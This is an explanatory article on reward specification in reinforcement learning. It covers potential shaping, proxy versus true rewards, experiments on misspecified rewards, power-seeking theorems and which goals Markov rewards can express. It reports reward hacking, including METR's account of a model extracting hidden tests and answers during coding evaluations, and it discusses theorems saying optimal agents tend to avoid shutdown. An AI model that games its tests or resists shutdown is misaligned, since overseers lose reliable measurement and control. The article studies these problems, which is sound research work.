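# Reward functions that never incentivise undesired behaviour: formal conditions for safe reward specification in reinforcement learning

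## Reward functions, policies and what it means to incentivise a behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving a number, called a reward, after each action. The reward function is the rule that generates these numbers. A designer writes it by hand or fits it to data, and a training algorithm then changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Chess programs can learn this way, and developers of language models often use a form of reinforcement learning in the last stage of training.

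The reward function is the training algorithm's only information about what the designer wants. If an unwanted behaviour earns more total reward than the intended one, training pushes towards the unwanted behaviour. Researchers have proposed several formal conditions under which this cannot happen, and these conditions are not equivalent.

### States, actions and value

Most of this work models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states that the world can be in and a set of actions the agent can take. A start distribution gives the probabilities of the first state, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward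 t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state and reward don't depend on earlier history.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks one action per state. Following a policy produces a path through the states, and each path has a discounted sum of rewards. The policy's value, J, is the average of that sum over all the paths the policy might take. A reward function therefore ranks policies by value, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

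For example, suppose an environment has two states, A and B. In each, the agent can stay or switch, and both actions always succeed. The agent starts in A, the discount factor is 0.5, and the reward is 3 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A. If the policy is to switch immediately and then stay in B for ever, the step in A has weight 1, and the steps in B have weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1. The discounted number of visits is therefore 1 for each state, and the policy's value is 0 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 3.

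These discounted totals are the policy's visit counts. Each is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes a given action in a given state. An agent that never leaves A has counts of 2 and 0, and a value of 0. One that alternates between the states for ever has counts of 4/3 and 2/3, and a value of 2. The counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here, so a policy determines only how this total is divided among state-action pairs.

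Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the general rule as follows, with F for the visit counts of policy π:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a.

(If the reward also depends on the next state, we first average it over the next states that the action can lead to.) The policy and the environment alone determine the visit counts. The reward then weights the count for each state and action, so value is linear in the visit counts.

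Linearity strongly restricts what a reward function can incentivise. Each policy can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward function defines a direction in that space, and the value of a policy is how far its point lies in that direction. Policies of equal value lie on a flat slice. Changing the reward can tilt the slices but cannot bend them. In the two-state example, suppose the designer wants the agent to divide its visits 1.5 to 0.5, halfway between never leaving A and moving to B for good. No reward that depends only on the state can make that division the only optimum. If A gives more reward than B, never leaving A is best. If B gives more, moving at once is best. If they give the same, every policy ties. Skalse and colleagues find that a written reward which can never mislead is very hard to come by, and they trace this to the same linearity.

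Value is not linear in the action probabilities, though. An agent that tosses a coin once at the start to decide whether to stay in A or move to B permanently has visit counts of 1.5 and 0.5 and a value of 1.5. If it instead tosses the coin at every step it spends in A, it leaves sooner on average, so the counts are 4/3 and 2/3 and the value is 2.

### Paying for progress

An agent that receives no reward until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice known as reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm set an agent the task of balancing on a bicycle and driving it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles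 with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected a reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

Such mishaps were familiar by the following year, when Ng, Harada and Russell published *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They traced the mishaps to bonuses of the wrong form and worked out which form is safe. Klassen's lecture slides of the same title (2016) shrink the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, the final step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Riding directly to the goal from the far end gives a total reward of −3 + 100 = 97.

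If each step towards the last position also earns a bonus of 3, the total for the three-step direct ride rises to 106. But a step forward and a step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1, so a rider who goes back and forth a thousand times before finishing earns 1,106. There is no longer a best way of reaching the goal, because one more detour always adds another point. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes this. A detour then loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus, and the direct ride is best again.

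The general form of the repair is potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each step from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's row, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has potential 9. The designer can choose any potentials, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the choice does not change the optimal policies.

The proof is short. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted sum of the added amounts is

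[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) in the next, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on, in what is called a telescoping sum. After T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term tends to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the start state, and no policy can affect the start state. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the proof in this form and compares the potential to potential energy in physics, where the work done on a journey depends on the end points and not on the route.

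Since every policy gains or loses the same amount, the ranking of all policies is preserved, a stronger result than the theorem's claim about optimal policies. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Ng and his co-authors proved this shift for optimal policies and remarked that extending it to arbitrary policies is straightforward. Klassen concludes that, in practice, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

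### Different numbers, same ranking

Potential shaping can change a reward function so much that it no longer resembles the original. The table shows the two-state example after shaping with a potential of 4 for A and −2 for B.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −2 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | −5 |
| Stay in B | 3 | 4 |
| Switch from B to A | 3 | 7 |

All four entries differ, but every policy's value falls by exactly 4, the potential of the start state. Moving to B for good falls from 3 to −1, shuttling from 2 to −2, and never leaving A from 0 to −4. The largest number in the right-hand column is the reward for switching from B back to A, which the best policy never does, so someone who tried to work out the favoured behaviour by reading the shaped reward line by line would probably get it wrong.

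Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also harmless, because it multiplies every value by that number. The gaps between policies change by the same factor, so a phrase like "within 0.1 of the best" is meaningful only once the scale is fixed. Adding a constant to every step's reward is safe in a discounted task that never ends, where it amounts to shaping with the same potential in every state. It is not safe when episodes can end early. In the row of positions, adding 2 to each step's reward would change it from -1 to +1, giving the rider an incentive to delay arriving.

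The telescoping argument can also fail if an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, because the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not vanish and depends on where the agent ends up. If the two-state task stops after one step, the original reward is 0 for either action, but the shaped reward is −2 for staying in A and −5 for the other action. The standard precaution, which *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) adopts, is to set the potential of terminal states to zero.

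Under the theorem, single steps of a loop may earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping (*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). People sometimes summarise this, not quite accurately, as "a loop earns no shaping reward". *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives figures for an agent that navigates a grid with a discount factor of 0.99. A round trip between two neighbouring cells takes six steps, because the agent has to turn round twice. If the agent is rewarded for progress but not penalised for retreat, repeating the trip for ever earns up to about 2.0. With potential shaping, one round trip earns at most about 0.06, and repeating it for ever earns −Φ(s₀) in total, the same amount that every other policy receives from that cell.

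Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping is the only safe addition to the reward if the designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities, because any other bonus changes the optimal policies in some environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that this remains true even when the designer can rule out some transitions as impossible, provided the remaining ones leave the agent enough choice about where it goes next.

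If the transition probabilities are known, reward can also be redistributed among the possible next states without changing how policies are ranked, as long as the expected reward for each action in each state stays the same. Suppose an attempt to switch from A to B succeeds half the time. A reward of 6 for success and 0 for failure then has the same average as a reward of 3 for every attempt. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, in a given environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when positive scaling, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution can turn the first into the second. Equivalence that relies on redistribution can fail if the transition probabilities change. If attempts succeeded nine times in ten, the reward for success would average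 5.4 per attempt, while the flat reward would still be 3.

Two rewards that rank all policies in the same order are equivalent, and researchers use this equivalence to build measures of distance between rewards. Having the same optimal policies is a much weaker condition, because the rewards can still rank other policies differently. For example, if the original two-state reward gave −7 instead of 3 for switching from B to A, moving to B for good would still be best, with a value of 3, but shuttling would drop from second place to last, at about −4.7, below never leaving A. An agent that optimises perfectly would behave the same under either reward, but one that stops improving before it reaches an optimal policy might behave differently.

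### The reward one writes and the reward one means

In practice, specifying a reward involves two reward functions, the true reward and the proxy reward. The true reward would rank policies as the designer really wants, but usually nobody has written it down. Training optimises the proxy reward, which a person wrote or an algorithm learned from examples. In the bicycle task, the true reward is something like "reach the goal, and soon", and the proxy adds a bonus for heading the right way. Circling scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward, which researchers call reward hacking.

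The true reward is an idealisation, since for certain goals no reward function captures the designer's wishes exactly. It still lets us say precisely what makes a proxy wrong. A proxy is wrong only if it ranks policies differently from the true reward in some way that matters. It can differ from the true reward in every entry and be perfectly good, like the shaped reward in the table.

A reward function incentivises a behaviour when it gives policies that show the behaviour a higher value than policies that do not. Even with a correct reward function, training can produce an agent with some other aim that happened to score well. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* separates this problem, called inner alignment, from outer alignment, the problem of specifying the goal, and acknowledges that inner alignment may be the bigger problem.

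### Four meanings of "never"

"This reward never incentivises undesired behaviour" can mean at least four things, which a hypothetical example helps distinguish. A delivery robot chooses once, at the start of the day, whether to take one of three routes or stay in the depot. The proxy reward measures parcels delivered, while the true reward also counts the danger to children in a school yard.

| Choice | Proxy value | True value | Permitted? |
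|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| School yard | 9.8 | −50 | No |
| Back road (current practice) | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The weakest condition is that every policy with the highest proxy value must belong to a set of policies the designer considers acceptable. The robot's proxy meets this condition, because the main road is the only optimum. The designer needs only to specify the acceptable policies, not a true reward. However, the condition covers only agents that optimise perfectly. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often settles on policies short of the optimum and that its results vary considerably from run to run, which matters here because the school yard's proxy value is only 0.2 below the main road's.

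One can therefore require that every near-optimal policy, meaning one whose proxy value is within some tolerance ε of the best, be permitted. With a tolerance of 0.1, the robot's proxy passes if only deterministic policies count. With a tolerance of 0.5 it fails, and the designer has to lower the school yard's score. Random policies complicate this condition. A robot that takes the main road 99 days in 100 and the school yard on the remaining day has a proxy value of 9.998, and would still reach 9.9 if the school yard scored 0. So the condition makes sense either for deterministic policies or with a permitted set that includes policies with rare lapses.

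Both of these conditions concern only the top of the ranking. Skalse and colleagues consider the whole ranking and require that no increase in proxy value ever lower the true value. Formally, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable if there are no two policies such that the proxy ranks one strictly higher than the other and the true reward ranks it strictly lower. The condition is this strong because they assume nothing about the path training takes from one policy to the next. The robot's proxy fails it, since moving from the back road to the school yard raises the proxy value by 3.8 and lowers the true value by 56. A reward can meet this condition and still violate the mildest one. If a proxy gives the same reward for every choice, no change of policy can raise its value, so the condition holds, but every policy is then optimal, including the school yard.

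A designer whose current practice is acceptable may settle for a different guarantee, that optimising the proxy will produce a policy with a true value no lower than that of a reference policy, such as current practice. For the robot, this means a true value of at least 6. Training meets that requirement if it finds the main road but not if it stops at the school yard, even though the proxy is the same in both cases. The guarantee therefore depends on the method of optimisation as well as the reward, which is why results of this kind usually limit how far or in what manner the agent may optimise. An unhackable proxy would provide the guarantee whenever the new policy scores strictly higher on the proxy than the reference does. How much the guarantee requires also depends on the reference. If the firm's robots had already been crossing the school yard, a new route with a true value of −49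 would count as no worse.

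## Why hand-written rewards end up rewarding unwanted behaviour

The error in the bicycle reward is easy to find and repair once someone has watched the agent ride in circles. Many errors in hand-written rewards are harder to notice, because the reward looks sensible and matches the designer's judgement of nearly every policy they try. A designer may leave out, wrongly weight or badly measure something that matters, tune the numbers until one training run looks good, or not foresee the situation in which the reward fails. The main controlled experiments on these errors date from 2022 and 2023 and used small agents in simulations, but current language models still exploit flaws in the way people score them.

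### What the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when leaving something out of an objective is certain to do harm. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so eventually raising one attribute means lowering another. The person gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then gradually changes the world until it can't raise the proxy any further.

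Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the model requires the squares of the four values to add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The table shows one possible course from a made-up starting point, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

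| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and the true utility rise together until the midway point, so a designer who checked the results before then would conclude that the proxy works. After that, each gain in revenue and engagement adds less to true utility than the accompanying loss of diversity and well-being takes away, and true utility ends below its starting value.

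As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. This isn't always disastrous. In the table, the minimum is zero and the final loss is about 2 points. But in their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any level of utility u, optimising an incomplete proxy leads to a result below u if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

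The theorem's conclusion holds if and only if, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition, because each further unit of revenue is then worth less relative to the resources it uses. The condition fails if gaining a unit of revenue always means losing one unit of diversity and the two are always worth the same, because the robot could then trade one for the other indefinitely without changing the total utility.

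The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among feasible states with utility of at least u. Under the condition, the robot can still lower an omitted attribute from there and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score. The new state then scores higher than every feasible state with utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u. The same is true of any feasible state that scores at least as high as the new one.

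The model also assumes that every attribute competes with the others for resources. In practice, an omitted attribute sometimes supports a measured one, and the theorem does not apply in those cases. For example, if users leave a site whose content has become repetitive, falling diversity reduces revenue, so a system that maximises revenue will preserve some diversity.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two repairs. The first is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a true gain, though they concede that this is difficult when the list of omitted attributes is long and unknown. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it contains the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. In the first row of the table, revenue yields 0.5 and diversity about 0.07, so revenue belongs in the proxy. In the second row,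 all four attributes yield 0.1, and the designer should stop the robot. Such revision guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the designer's checks. If the robot might destroy large amounts of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the designer can rule out a loss only by switching the robot off at once.

### Wrong weights and wrong measures

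A reward can include everything the designer values and still rank policies wrongly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, COVID restrictions, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin treatment for diabetes. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. In some simulations, the largest network had ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

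For five of the nine proxy rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour once its network reached a certain size.

| Error in the proxy | Example | Proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
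| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

Wrong measures did more damage than wrong weights in these nine cases, but that is too few to establish a rule. The rate of five out of nine is also not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice, because the experimenters made all nine wrong on purpose.

The average-speed proxy shows how a sudden fall can happen. Cars from a slip road have to merge on to a highway, and the agent controls some of the cars. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, which can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars and a merge slows all of them from 30 to 28 metres per second. If one car stops instead and the other 19 continue at 30, the average is 28.5, so the proxy is higher even though the passengers in the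 stopped car never get to work.

The insulin case is more debatable. The proxy measured the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the larger networks reduced that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the patient's expected costs, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. On those figures, the safer treatment cost more than it saved. Many patients would want the safer treatment anyway, and it counts as a failure only because the experimenters assumed that the patient cares about cost alone.

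As with larger networks, problems arose when the traffic agents could control their acceleration more finely. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. Testing a reward on a weak agent may therefore tell a designer little about how a stronger agent will behave under it. A steady trend across weaker agents is no assurance either, because the true reward can fall suddenly.

A proxy's correlation with the true reward offers little protection against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found that it was usually strongly positive, even for proxies that led to reward hacking, although it was negative for the average-speed proxy. A correlation describes the situations that a particular policy usually reaches, and optimisation changes those situations. The delivery robot's proxy agreed exactly with the true reward on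 three of its four choices, but this agreement would not have helped once the robot tried the school yard.

They also tested simple detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

### Tuning by trial and error

The researchers planted the errors in these experiments, but Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied errors that designers make on their own in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They first surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people each design a reward function in a one-hour session. All 30 had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students.

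In this small task, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The aim is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every fed step and 0 for every other step would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added other incentives, and 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy performed worse than the intended one in some layouts of the grid.

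One participant gave a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. With these reasonable-looking rewards, an agent can collect 0.5 at every step by staying at the water and never eating. A rough calculation shows when this is better than walking to the food. If the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps and gain an extra 0.5 on each, or about 5 in total. It then has to walk back hungry and thirsty, which loses 0.55 per step compared with staying at the water. When the food is three steps away, the agent loses 1.65 on the return, so the trip is worthwhile. When the food is nine steps away, it loses 4.95, which cancels the gain, and on about six trips in ten it gets thirsty on the way there and eats nothing. The optimal policy is then to stay at the water and never eat.

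The participants' remarks during the sessions suggest that they chose such numbers by judging single steps, whereas the training algorithm compares policies by their total reward. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions by how good each is to be in and chose numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time.

Trial and error may not correct this, because a disappointing run can have many causes besides the reward. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward that the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was correct in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. In one case, the discarded reward led to about 138,000 fed steps over all of training, compared with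 about 1,000 for the final choice.

In one experiment, agents were trained on 5,196 reward functions under different settings. The rewards' ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 had almost no relation to their ranking with 0.8 (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). So a designer who keeps whichever reward produced the best run has partly selected for that run's settings, and may have to start again if the algorithm changes.

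The participants worked for an hour on one toy problem, and professionals with weeks to work would presumably catch some of these mistakes. But professionals seldom have only four numbers to choose, or a correct answer to check them against.

### Situations nobody pictured

The participants' rewards worked best in the layouts that are easiest to reason about. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, compared with only 47% when they were in diagonally opposite corners. A careful designer could have checked all 12 layouts, but not every policy. On the smaller grid, one layout has 64 states and six actions, which allows more than 10^49 deterministic policies, and a designer sees only the few that training produces.

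Unanticipated policies are sometimes bizarre. Skalse and colleagues cite a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course, and an electronic circuit, evolved by automated search, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the game Riverraid for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game continues, so they score highly without playing.

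Krakovna and colleagues published a collection of such cases in 2020. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites it to support the claim that many agents trained on hard-coded rewards learn to exploit them, sometimes through bugs in the training environment. Such collections show that the problem occurs in many forms, but not how common it is, because they don't include the rewards that worked.

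One response is to fit the reward to people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. This avoids the most obvious errors, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives an example from 2020 in which language models produced text that scored very highly on the fitted reward but badly with human raters.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the proxy reward for today's language models may come from human annotations, labels from another AI system, or a program that checks the output. The checking program is a hand-written reward. A typical one runs the model's code on a set of tests and rewards each pass, but the tests cover only cases that somebody thought of. If they check a sorting function on three lists, a function that stores the three sorted lists and returns them gets the full reward. Adding tests makes this shortcut less convenient,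 but the reward still depends only on the cases in the test set.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into the same difficulty in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same software set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code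 that set out the expected answer.

The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first figure would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and METR doubts that the model's abilities far exceed its competitors', so the 270-hour figure mostly reflects the scoring rule. METR also cautions that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

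The result shows that a scoring rule can fail on a capable model even when specialists wrote it and were looking for cheating. It doesn't identify the cause of the cheating, because METR's test score is not the reward OpenAI used to train the model. METR is somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly. If later models cheat much less, METR would worry that they might have learned to avoid detection.

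### Why more general agents make the problem harder

Daniel Dewey gave an early general statement of the problem in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014). He argued that as agents become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes both harder and more important. A more general agent has more ways to raise its reward, all of which the designer has to rank correctly, and a more autonomous agent acts with less supervision, so a mistake can do more damage before anyone intervenes. Designers of a chess program can largely ignore the issue because the program can score only by winning games. Dewey argued for the principle informally and did not estimate how fast the difficulty grows. The traffic simulations fit it on a small scale, since the same proxy was adequate for small networks but failed with larger ones.

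*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains a theorem about keeping options open, a behaviour that many different rewards favour. For example, suppose a robot at a junction can turn left and switch off permanently, or turn right and choose one of two rooms to stay in for ever. If the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and only the long-run average matters, switching off is optimal in the two of the six possible orders that give it the 3. Turning right is optimal in the other four. With nine rooms and ten different rewards, switching off would be optimal in only one tenth of the orders.

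The general proof uses a swap. Suppose the options after turning right include a copy of the options after turning left, after relabelling some states. If a reward function makes left strictly better, then exchanging the rewards of the matching states makes right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the exchange, so among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favour right as favour left. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. For agents that maximise average reward, Turner and colleagues show that keeping options open usually includes avoiding shutdown, because a robot that has switched off can't reach any other final situation.

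"At least as many" is a weak bound, and the nine-room example suggests the true share is often much larger. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows this in a small example from the earlier paper, where at least three quarters of the shuffled rewards make avoiding the terminal state optimal. It adds that perhaps only one in a million rewards on the states of Pac-Man would make it best for the player to die immediately.

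These results apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments with the required symmetry. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved it.

Designers don't assign rewards at random, but the theorem gives every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, including millions that no one would write. A designer who wants the robot to switch off at the end of its shift can give that outcome the 3, and the theorem doesn't predict how often designers will remember to do so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that avoids harmful incentives of this kind. The theorem therefore describes what a designer should expect from a reward written with no thought for shutdown, and doesn't give the probability that a carefully written reward will fail.

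Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a related objection to arguments that AI systems will disempower humanity. He distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve many goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, and both from the much stronger claim that it will do so to a catastrophic degree. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He concludes that Turner and colleagues' theorem does not establish the strongest claim. Here, caring about other people counts as part of the reward function, so his example illustrates how much a reward that includes such concerns can differ from a typical shuffled one. Designers would still face the original difficulty of writing or training such a reward.

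Thorstad also doubts that misspecified goals are as dangerous for language models as for older agents. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do when a forbidden shortcut would raise its score, and METR's test provides direct evidence that a far more capable model takes such shortcuts. But extracting the answers to a coding task is far less serious than disempowering humanity, so METR's findings don't refute his main conclusion.

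## Choosing a reward so that only permitted policies are optimal

The weakest of the four conditions requires that every optimal policy be permitted. The designer lists the permitted policies, or gives a rule that picks them out, and looks for a reward under which no other policy is optimal. If the designer knows one permitted deterministic policy, such a reward always exists. Finding one is harder when the reward should make several policies equally good or stay close to a reward already in use.

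### One policy at a time

Skalse and colleagues construct a reward function for any deterministic policy. In each state, the policy's action earns 0 and every other action earns −1. The chosen policy then has a value of 0, the highest possible. A policy that departs from it in a state it reaches has some chance of earning −1, so its value is below 0. For the delivery robot, the main road would earn 0, and the back road, the school yard and the depot would each earn −1.

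Policies that differ only in states they never reach still have equal value. In the two-state example, a policy that stays in A forever gets the same value whatever action it prescribes for B. This is harmless unless something pushes the agent into B. The construction also can't single out a policy that chooses at random, because always taking one of the actions it chooses between earns just as much reward.

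In an earlier argument, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*) use rewards that depend on the whole history. The designer collects all the histories that count as acceptable behaviour, and the agent receives a reward every few steps if its history so far is in the collection. An optimal policy then stays within the collection with probability 1, provided that some policy can do so. They call this example trivial. They wanted to learn rewards from users' feedback, and they warn that a learned model might be too small to represent such a reward, need too much data or generalise wrongly.

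Both constructions restate the designer's list as a reward. Someone who can write down the right action for every state could program the agent directly instead of training it. The penalties also don't distinguish serious mistakes from harmless ones. The robot loses 1 point whether it takes the back road or crosses the school yard, so if training stops short of the optimum, the reward doesn't favour the harmless mistake.

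### Sets that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied richer descriptions of what a designer wants. They pointed out that naming only the best policy does not distinguish an agent that walks into a fire from one that stands still at the start. They considered three kinds of task, all for deterministic policies in a finite environment with a fixed discount factor.

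| Task | What the designer supplies | What the reward must do |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | A list of permitted policies | Give them all the same value, above every other policy's |
| Ordering of policies | Comparisons between some or all policies | Give values that agree with every comparison |
| Ordering of trajectories | Comparisons between state-action sequences of a fixed length | Give discounted sums of rewards that agree with every comparison |

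Trajectory orderings can express instructions such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a nearer landmark within twenty". A looser version for sets of policies allows the permitted policies to have different values, as long as each has a higher value than every forbidden one.

The main negative result is that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. For example, suppose an agent passes two junctions and turns left or right at each. It reaches the second junction whichever way it turns at the first. The designer wants one left turn and one right turn, in either order. Writing LR for left then right, the values of the four policies satisfy

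J(LR) + J(RL) = J(LL) + J(RR).

The values of LR and RL add up to the same total as those of LL and RR, because each pair includes the reward for each turn at each junction once, with the same discount. If LR and RL are both optimal with a value of 10, then the values of LL and RR must add up to 20. Neither can exceed 10, so both are optimal as well. The looser version fails for the same reason, because if LR and RL were each better than both LL and RR, their total would be higher.

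More generally, whether an action is optimal in a state depends on what can happen from there on, and a Markov reward does not depend on how the agent got there. If left and right are both optimal at each junction, every combination of them is optimal too. Abel and colleagues find that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor would not let a Markov reward express the task.

Even in a very small environment, there may be many orderings of the policies that no reward function can produce. Skalse and colleagues examined a task with two states and two actions, where the action determines the next state and the starting state is random. The four deterministic policies can be strictly ordered in 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them. Any reward function that gives three of the policies the same value also gives that value to the fourth.

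A less artificial example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. This permits four policies, one per direction, but no reward on positions and moves makes these four better than all the others, because such a reward can't depend on earlier moves. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that Markov rewards can't rank AB and BA equally above AA and BB, but reward machines can, because they let the reward depend on a limited memory of earlier events.

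A designer can still meet the mildest condition. At the two junctions, the designer can pick LR and use the single-policy construction to make it the only optimal policy. RL is then no longer optimal, but the condition does not require every permitted policy to be optimal. The negative result matters to a designer who wants to leave the choice open, perhaps because they don't know in advance which permitted policy will be easier to learn.

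### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

Once the visit counts are known, a policy's value is linear in the rewards, so "this policy is better than that one" becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues use this to turn the design problem for a set of permitted policies into a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently.

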